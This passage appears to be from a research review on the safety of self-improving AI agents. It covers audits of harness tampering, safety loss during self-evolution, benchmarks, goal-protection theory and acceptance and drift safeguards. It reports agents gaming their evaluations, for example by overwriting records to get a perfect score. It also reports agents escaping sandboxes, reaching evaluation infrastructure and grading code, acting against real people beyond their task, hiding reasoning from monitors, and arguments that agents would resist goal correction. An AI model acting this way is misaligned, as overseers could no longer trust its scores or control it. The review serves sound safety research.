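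*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines the published records of real runs for such problems. It defines "harness tampering" as edits that break a requirement for how a system runs, measures, selects, records or passes on its versions. One example is a two-line edit that replaces the recorded accuracy with a perfect score. The auditor, the model GPT 5.6 Luna, flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of Hyperagents' iterations. The flagged edits often persisted in the best agent's lineage.

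These rates are probably much higher than the rate of real cheating. The definition covers edits regardless of their intent or whether they helped the agent, so it includes careless record-keeping. In a test with planted examples, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, though real edits may be easier to judge because the harmless examples were written to resemble the bad ones. The agents in both systems also can't edit the outer loop's evaluator, so many of the flagged edits may have had no effect on the choice of parents.

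Selection can also reduce gaming. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from AIDE², the system that improves machine-learning research agents, on a kind of programming task not used in the run. The rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32% along the evolved lineage, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The run never scored gaming directly. However, the research agents worked towards a visible score while the outer loop graded their solutions on hidden data, so an agent gained nothing by inflating only the visible score. These results come from a single lineage.

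### Safety losses without an attacker

An agent can become less safe while it gets better at honest work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They studied systems that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls that produces an answer). The table gives four of their comparisons.

| What changed | System and model | Measure | Before | After |
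|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Refused requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Completed unsafe computer tasks | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refused requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refused requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested four models before and after this training, and all four became less safe on every test. On a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites after it trained on tasks of increasing difficulty. *Safe Evolution with Circuit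 Anchors* (2026) reports that models from three families refused 96–99% of harmful requests before self-evolution and about 70–75% after 500 steps of it.

The memory and workflow results are more relevant to agents that rewrite their scaffolds, because the model's weights stayed the same. SE-Agent spent three rounds on 50 SWE-bench problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its prompt, the model refused far fewer requests for malicious code, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment only compared prompts with and without the strategies, so the cause could be their content or just having a long block of coding advice in the prompt.

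AFlow spent 20 iterations improving a workflow for harmless coding problems. The winning workflow wrote three answers and had the model choose or combine them. If the request was harmful, this last step could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous. Nothing in the workflow looks unsafe, and the coding tests included no harmful requests that could have exposed the problem.

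Shao and colleagues also gave seven models records of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated an action that had earned good ratings but now harmed the user or the company. None did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the experiment tested how models respond to misleading experience but did not measure how often they would encounter it.

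Rewarding a single bad decision can be enough to make an agent less safe. In a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions, an agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a sharp early loss of safety even when agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, and none of the models recovered later in the run.

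The results on tools are harder to interpret. Eight models each made a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. Across 25 such cases, they acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The test didn't include agents that could not reuse tools, so it doesn't show how much of the risk came from self-improvement. In a separate test, six models examined public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the projects. Failing to refuse such projects is a serious weakness, but an attacker would have to plant the code.

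The study's language models are now old, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. Shao and colleagues hypothesise that the causes include superficial safety training, too much trust in past experience and a strong focus on completing the task.

### SEABench: agents with and without self-improvement

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) aimed to link safety failures to earlier updates by pairing each self-improving agent with a twin that used the same model but could not update itself. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of emails, calendars, health records, finances and other data.

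The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. In the first five tasks of each sequence, an agent can change its operating instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback, but not its weights. The next five tasks test safety, with updates switched off. The risk is that a habit learned in one setting carries over to another. For instance, an agent may learn to gather every relevant record for a medical appointment, then share the same details when an employer asks a question.

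The researchers used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Self-improvement raised the share of safety-test tasks that the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the self-improving agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while their twins failed none.

The twin's zero is largely a result of the method. The benchmark started with safety tests that the twin had passed, then revised each one up to five times to find a version that only the self-improving agent failed. The 43.9% therefore shows that a search can find such failures, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in ordinary use.

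Das and colleagues also counted failures across all the versions the search tried. The self-improving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32.2%) and their twins 833 times (24.3%). This comparison is fairer because the twins could fail too. But these tasks came from the same search, so the 8-point gap probably still overstates the difference on ordinary tasks.

In the selected tests, the failure rate was 55.8% for agents that changed their tools, 38.8% for those that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only when asked. Failure rates also varied by model, from 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna to 60.8% for Kimi K2.5.

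The researchers also had an AI annotate 480 of Kimi K2.5's reasoning traces without telling it which runs had failed. The self-improving agents overrode a safety boundary in 39.2% of traces, compared with 20.8% for their twins. They kept an unsupported claim in 69.6% of traces, compared with 43.3% for the twins.

The twin comparison links failures to the updates as a whole, because the twin has none of them. To attribute a failure to a particular update, researchers would need a third agent that differed only in that update. Das and colleagues instead had Kimi K2.5 judge whether an earlier update had caused each failure, which is weaker evidence.

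### Selection for improvement ability remains untested

None of the systems in these two studies selects versions by how well they produce better successors. AFlow chooses workflows by their task performance. SE-Agent and the SEABench agents update themselves as they work, without competition between lineages. Absolute-Zero comes closest, because it rewards the model for setting problems it can learn from, but it doesn't compare versions by their descendants.

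The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE² don't select for improvement ability either, because their outer loops don't use the scores of an agent's descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, MetaSkill-Evolve and Escher-Loop use improvement ability to guide the search, but none of these safety studies tested them. So there is good evidence that self-improvement can reduce safety, but only an argument that selecting for improvement ability makes this worse. A direct test would start every run with the same agent and a benchmark with a known loophole, then choose parents by their own scores in some runs and by their descendants' scores in others. It would then compare how widely agents exploit the loophole under each method.

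### Bias copied from the labels

An agent that follows a benchmark's rules can still learn something undesirable if the benchmark's answers are biased. In Hyperagents, for example, agents that review papers earn points by agreeing with past decisions to accept or reject them. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a system will reproduce any bias in those decisions and may amplify it.

Suppose human reviewers receive 100 papers from well-known laboratories and 100 of equal quality from little-known ones, and accept 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. An agent that can't tell good papers from bad ones would agree with about half of these decisions by guessing, but with 60% by accepting every paper from the well-known laboratories and rejecting the rest. The higher-scoring rule widens the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates from 20 percentage points to 100.

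Testing on held-out papers would not reveal a bias learned from human reviewers, because the same kind of reviewers decided on those papers too. An improver might also learn to look for patterns in human decisions and use them in other tasks. One evolved mathematics grader already had estimates in its prompt of how often each mark occurs. The experiments don't show whether the evolved paper reviewers picked up a bias towards particular laboratories. Zhang and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since an agent that copies human decisions could make the hidden biases in those decisions easier to measure.

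### Could lineages protect their goals?

A more speculative worry is that agents could come to protect their own goals from change. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI agents would try to do this, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent will never choose to change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change strictly increases expected value, as measured by its present utility function.

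Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed when this argument holds. Suppose an agent's goal is to solve tasks, and it expects to solve 60. It could instead adopt a goal that it would satisfy by doing nothing. If it judges the future by its present goal, it refuses, because after the switch it would solve no tasks. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, it accepts, because it would satisfy the new goal perfectly. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification could also change its goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees its consequences and judges them by its present utility function.

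"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's present goal. If the designers chose that goal badly, an agent that protects it will resist correction.

These proofs cover agents that choose actions by maximising expected utility. An agent built on a language model has no explicit utility function, so the proofs don't apply to it directly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues, without relying on utility functions, that natural selection operates on systems that compete and vary, and that selfish ones usually have an advantage. If AI systems compete for use and influence, the most successful may be those that pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

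"Selfish" describes a trait's effects and doesn't imply a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. An improver that raises scores by writing unreadable code would be selfish by that definition. In an archive, a lineage that gained influence over its own evaluation would tend to have more children, whether or not any agent in it had a goal.

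### Why current systems are less exposed

Most self-modifying agents run on a frozen model, so selection can't build a new disposition into the weights. Only text and code pass from parent to child, and people can read both. This limits what a lineage can accumulate, but behaviour can still change, as when SE-Agent and AFlow refused fewer harmful requests with no change to their weights. Some newer systems, such as MetaRSI, also train the model.

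Agents usually cannot edit the outer loop either. Hendrycks is concerned with open competition, in which AI systems spread because people and companies adopt them, whereas in an archive a rule written by people determines which agents have children. But the loop may depend on records that the agents produce, and agent 114 got its perfect score by changing those records. When Hyperagents wrote its own rules for choosing parents, Zhang and colleagues reported none that favoured an agent's own descendants.

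Runs also last a few hundred iterations at most. A complicated strategy for protecting a goal would probably need many inherited changes, and each would have to survive selection. Simple forms of gaming need far less time, as agent 114's two modifications show.

No lineage in these systems has yet been shown to protect its goals. Zhang and colleagues monitored the performance and code changes of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. This is reassuring about those runs, but the monitoring was not designed to elicit goal protection. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their own work was never unsafe, but say that larger versions could be.

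## Safeguards and their limits

Safeguards for self-modifying agents can limit what the agents' code can reach, what the agents can edit and which edits survive, and they can set how people check the results. None of these is enough alone. A sandbox, for example, can stop a harmful edit from damaging other computers, but the edit can still raise the agent's score and spread to its descendants.

### Containment

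In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran all agent-written code in Docker containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer. The agents could edit files in a restricted workspace and install common software packages, but they had no general access to the internet. Each container had limited running time, memory and computing power. The researchers logged every prompt, tool call, code change, failure and test result, and published the logs so that others could audit them.

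These limits suit work such as paper review, which needs no contact with the outside world, but they are harder to maintain for work that does. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the researchers had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design.

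In another cybersecurity test, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. AISI reports that the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

The agents in these incidents were not rewriting themselves. In a self-modifying system, an agent that escaped its sandbox and scored higher as a result could also pass the method on to its descendants. Containment also protects outsiders only until someone deploys the best agent outside the sandbox, where it keeps whatever behaviours selection has favoured.

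### The closed outer loop

The outer loop in Hyperagents prevents agents from changing the tasks or the evaluator, and usually from changing how parents are chosen. An agent therefore can't simply give itself a perfect score, and it usually can't make itself the next parent.

Keeping the outer loop fixed limits how far the system can improve itself. A lineage that discovers a better way to search can't use it, and the agents can't replace tasks that no longer separate good versions from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed outer loop "limits full self-modifiability", though they consider it safer and more stable.

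Keeping the rule for choosing parents fixed seems to limit agents little, because the rules they wrote for themselves did no better than the handcrafted one. A fixed evaluator may limit them more, since fixed tasks and scoring are a possible reason the runs levelled off. The Red Queen Gödel Machine recovers some flexibility in evaluation with its anchored evaluators.

Every real system has some part it cannot modify, even if that is only its hardware. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could also modify the outer loop and the evaluation, then the environment in which the code runs, and eventually the hardware. Each step would remove a safeguard that the current experiments rely on.

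A closed loop can also fail without any agent editing it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 got a perfect score by changing the records that an automatic check read. The outer loop also stays closed only if the sandbox holds, because an agent that escapes may reach the evaluator directly. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers in July 2026, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

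### REUSE: accepting only proven gains

An acceptance rule decides which edits the system keeps. The simplest rule, keeping any version with a higher score, accepts many useless changes, as the null loop shows. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this happens. The highest-scoring of several candidates may just be the luckiest. Over many rounds, some useless candidate will do well by chance. Later candidates can also adapt to the test, because the improver has seen how earlier ones scored on it.

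Standard statistical corrections address the first two problems but not the third. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, addresses all three. It keeps a fixed set of evaluation tasks and compares each candidate with the current version on every task. The system tells the improver only whether it promoted a candidate and which one, not the scores or which tasks a candidate failed. The improver can use a separate set of development tasks without restriction.

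The comparison ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. Let *n₊* be the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, and *M* the number that exactly one of the two solves. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the chance of a result at least this good is at most

$$\pi = \Pr\left(\mathrm{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \geq n_+\right)$$

which is the chance of getting at least *n₊* heads in *M* tosses of a fair coin. REUSE promotes a candidate only if this number is very small.

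The decisions themselves still reveal something about the tasks, so REUSE allows for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. After two rounds with one candidate each, for example, there are four possible histories, because the system may have promoted neither candidate, only the first, only the second or both. For any given history, the next candidate would be the same whatever the evaluation tasks were, so an ordinary test is valid. REUSE divides its total allowance for error, *α*, among all these possible tests. In round *t*, after *p* promotions and with *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets

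$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

Part of this share goes to the test above, and the rest goes to a cautious estimate of the size of the gain. With probability at least 1 − *α*, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the kind of task the evaluation set represents.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. If *α* is 5%, each round has eight candidates, and half of each share goes to the promotion test, *π* must be below about 0.0008 in the first round. A typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the result on about 13 of 60 tasks, fixing seven and breaking six. A candidate that changed 13 results would have to fix all 13 to pass, since fixing 12 and breaking one gives a *π* of 0.0017. The test also gets stricter during the run. If an edit changes the result on 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, the smallest gain that passes rises from about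 1.0 percentage point in the first round to about 2.6 points in round 100 after three promotions.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that improves an ordinary machine-learning program for classifying forest land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers measured the true effect of each promoted change on 50,000 examples that no rule had used. The table shows the results of 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

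| Acceptance rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score among the candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Population of the best versions | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Parent choice as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error allowance divided evenly | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

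REUSE cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7%, for the population method, to zero, and it also made none with 10,000 examples. However, the rule that divided its error allowance evenly made none either, so the experiment doesn't show that allowing for every history was necessary. With 10,000 examples that rule gained 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19. Taking the highest score led to almost the same final gain as REUSE, so false promotions did little harm here, and the main benefit of REUSE was knowing which changes had really helped.

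Repeated use of a test may cause less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found this for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and for competitions on the data-science site Kaggle.

REUSE can't detect a fault in the scoring itself. If a loophole raises an agent's score on every task of a certain kind, REUSE will correctly certify the higher score. It also misses small real gains. Sun and colleagues leave the control of safety and cost to future work. If REUSE decided which agents entered an archive, it would exclude weaker agents that might lead to better ones. It is better suited to choosing which version to release, while the search explores freely on the development tasks.

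### RRSI: limiting proposals and selection

A second method restricts edits to prevent overfitting. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that may rewrite any part of an agent's scaffold, but with limits on the edits it proposes and keeps.

In coding runs, a candidate may combine up to four edits at the start of a run but only one by the end. Smaller changes have less room to fit the quirks of the tasks, and their effects are easier to judge. The improver also receives a record of every earlier edit and its effect. When progress stalls, the system reserves one of its two candidates for a part of the scaffold that it has not yet tried to change. It also marks for deletion any parts that have produced no recent gain.

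Before any tests, a critic reads the code change and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. A shortcut that the critic catches therefore never earns a score that could attract later edits. A candidate that gets past the critic must then meet a minimum score,

$$\hat{S}(H') \geq S^* - \delta$$

where *Ŝ(H′)* is the candidate's score, *S\** the best score so far and *δ* the amount by which the original scaffold's score varies between repeated tests. In coding, *δ* is 1.7 points. If each version only had to come within 1.7 points of the one before, ten small losses could add up to 17 points. Measuring from the best score prevents this.

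When the gain is larger than *δ*, a further rule limits the extra cost:

$$\Delta C \leq \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S$$

Here *ΔC* is the proportional increase in tokens used, *ΔS* is the gain in score, and *β₀* and *β₁* set how large an increase in tokens is acceptable. A candidate that succeeds on seven more of the coding benchmark's 178 attempts may use up to 185% more tokens. If the change in score is within the noise, a coding candidate has to use fewer tokens or add a kind of component, such as a memory or a tool, that no accepted edit has used before.

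Xia and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for every role. In one experiment, they evolved scaffolds on legal tasks, then tested them on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Version | Legal tasks used in the search | Average on other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No limits | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on selection only | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
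| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Without limits, the search gained 3.4 points on the tasks it used and only 0.6 on other tasks, while RRSI gained 1.1 points on the tasks it used and 3.9 on others. AI judges scored most of this work, so the evolved agents might have learned only to get higher scores from a judge. But in a separate engineering experiment scored by simulators, RRSI also gained 4.3 points on a benchmark that the search had not used.

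RRSI therefore defends well against shortcuts that work on only one benchmark, as long as the critic recognises them. The critic and the improver are the same model, so they may miss the same problems. The rules also don't test for unsafe behaviour. An edit that stops an agent from asking for confirmation before it deletes files would save tokens and mention no particular benchmark, so RRSI could accept it. RRSI could even encourage such an edit, because a precaution that never raises the score looks like an unproductive part.

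### SAHOO: watching for drift

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) monitors whether a system moves away from its original behaviour as it improves. In the experiments, the model Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its own answers but did not rewrite an agent's code, so the results are only indirect evidence about self-modifying agents.

After each revision, SAHOO compares the new answer with the first one in four ways and combines the differences into a Goal Drift Index:

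$$\mathrm{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}$$

The last term measures how far the overall pattern of recent answers has shifted. Sahoo and colleagues learned the weights from a small set of human-labelled examples. If the four differences are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the index is about 0.35. The process stops when the index exceeds a threshold, which was 0.44 in the experiments.

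SAHOO also checks each answer against explicit rules, such as a ban on invented facts, and stops if an answer breaks all of them. Finally, it estimates the risk of losing earlier gains:

$$R = \Phi\left(\frac{Q_{\max}-\delta-\hat{Q}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *Q_max* is the best quality so far, *δ* the smallest loss that matters, *Q̂* the quality that the recent trend predicts for the next revision, *σ* the usual variation and *Φ* the normal distribution function. If the best quality is 0.80, the prediction 0.74, *δ* 0.05 and *σ* 0.04, the risk is about 60%. Above a set threshold, the system warns its operators or pauses.

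Across 189 tasks, average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The answers contained no rule violations in coding or mathematics but 170 in truthfulness, most of which were invented facts.

The experiments included no comparison run without the safeguards, so the results don't show that SAHOO kept drift low. Some of the figures also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and it attributes 117 drops in quality to one task, although no task went through more than 20 revisions.

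The index measures how far answers have moved, not whether they have become worse, so a great improvement could exceed the threshold and a small change to one safety-critical line might barely register. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't reveal that the original behaviour was bad, can't enforce an unwritten rule, and may miss a system that deliberately evades detection.

### Why human review is strained

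People can catch problems that no automatic rule covers, but they can't read everything. One Hyperagents run on paper review and reward design used about 84 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly two years of full-time work to read that much, though some of the text is repeated. Sun and colleagues tested REUSE with improvement runs that could each propose up to 1,600 changes.

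Acceptance rules can reduce review work. With REUSE, a reviewer could read only the three to six changes that the system promoted in each run. An archive doesn't reduce the work in this way, because any working agent may become a parent. Reviewing edits one by one can also miss faults that appear only when several edits interact, or when an improver that looks harmless writes a flawed child.

Developers therefore increasingly use AI models to monitor AI agents. A monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). Monitoring works only if the agent's actions and written reasoning reveal what it is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

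A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

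In another experiment, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to take part. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

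When agents rewrite only their scaffolds, people can read every edit. But an edit doesn't always reveal its purpose, as agent 114's edit showed, and if the model plans without writing down its reasons, reviewers have only the edit to judge.

### Control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-Ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe a tension behind many of these trade-offs. People use open-ended search because it can find things they would not have thought of, and for the same reason they can't list in advance everything it should avoid. Their central question is whether anyone can predictably control such a system's creativity without losing what makes it useful.

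Keeping weaker agents in its archive helped the Darwin Gödel Machine find its best agent, but keeping them could also let a harmful lineage survive a temporary drop in score. One compromise is to allow wide exploration inside the sandbox and apply strict rules only when an agent leaves it, but safety then depends heavily on the sandbox.

In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Sheth and colleagues put more weight on the dangers. They argue that open-ended systems pose underexplored risks to alignment, predictability and control because they keep changing and build on their own output. If so, a safety test on the first agent is weak evidence about its descendants 80 generations later, and testing has to continue throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues see the goal differently, arguing that safety should not depend only on absolute guarantees or a complete understanding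 of the system, and that people also have to decide how much to trust it in return for its benefits.

Another proposal is to select for safety as well as task performance. The outer loop could add a safety score to the task score or require every parent to reach a minimum safety score. These two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and passes 95% of the safety tests, while another solves 60% and passes 75%. If safety counts for 30% as much as the task score, the totals are 78.5 and 82.5, so the less safe agent ranks higher. A minimum of 90% on the safety tests would exclude that agent however many tasks it solved.

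The main objection is that agents can game a safety score like any other score, as agent 114 did when it disabled the check for invented tool use. Selection could also favour agents that behave well only when they suspect a test. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

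Selecting for safety can still be useful despite this objection, because a search without it can remove precautions. But researchers who select for safety also need a second set of safety tests that never influences the search.

### What the laboratories' frameworks cover

The leading AI companies have policies for models that could speed up AI research. These policies set capability thresholds and call for stronger precautions when a model reaches them.

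The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

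The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* distinguishes between accelerating AI research and automating it. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can do all the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had one threshold for models that could replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company and another for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. It now also publishes reports with its own estimates of the risk and its arguments for them.

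These thresholds concern the speed of AI research as a whole, so a system that rewrites only its scaffold could develop unsafe behavior without coming near them. Scaffolds can still affect whether a model reaches a threshold. Given how much the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold raised a frozen model's coding score, a company that tests a model only in a simple scaffold may underestimate what the model can do.

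In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In October 2026, METR reviewed another of Anthropic's claims, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also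 led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited ability is the main reason the risk is low, that reason weakens as models become more capable.
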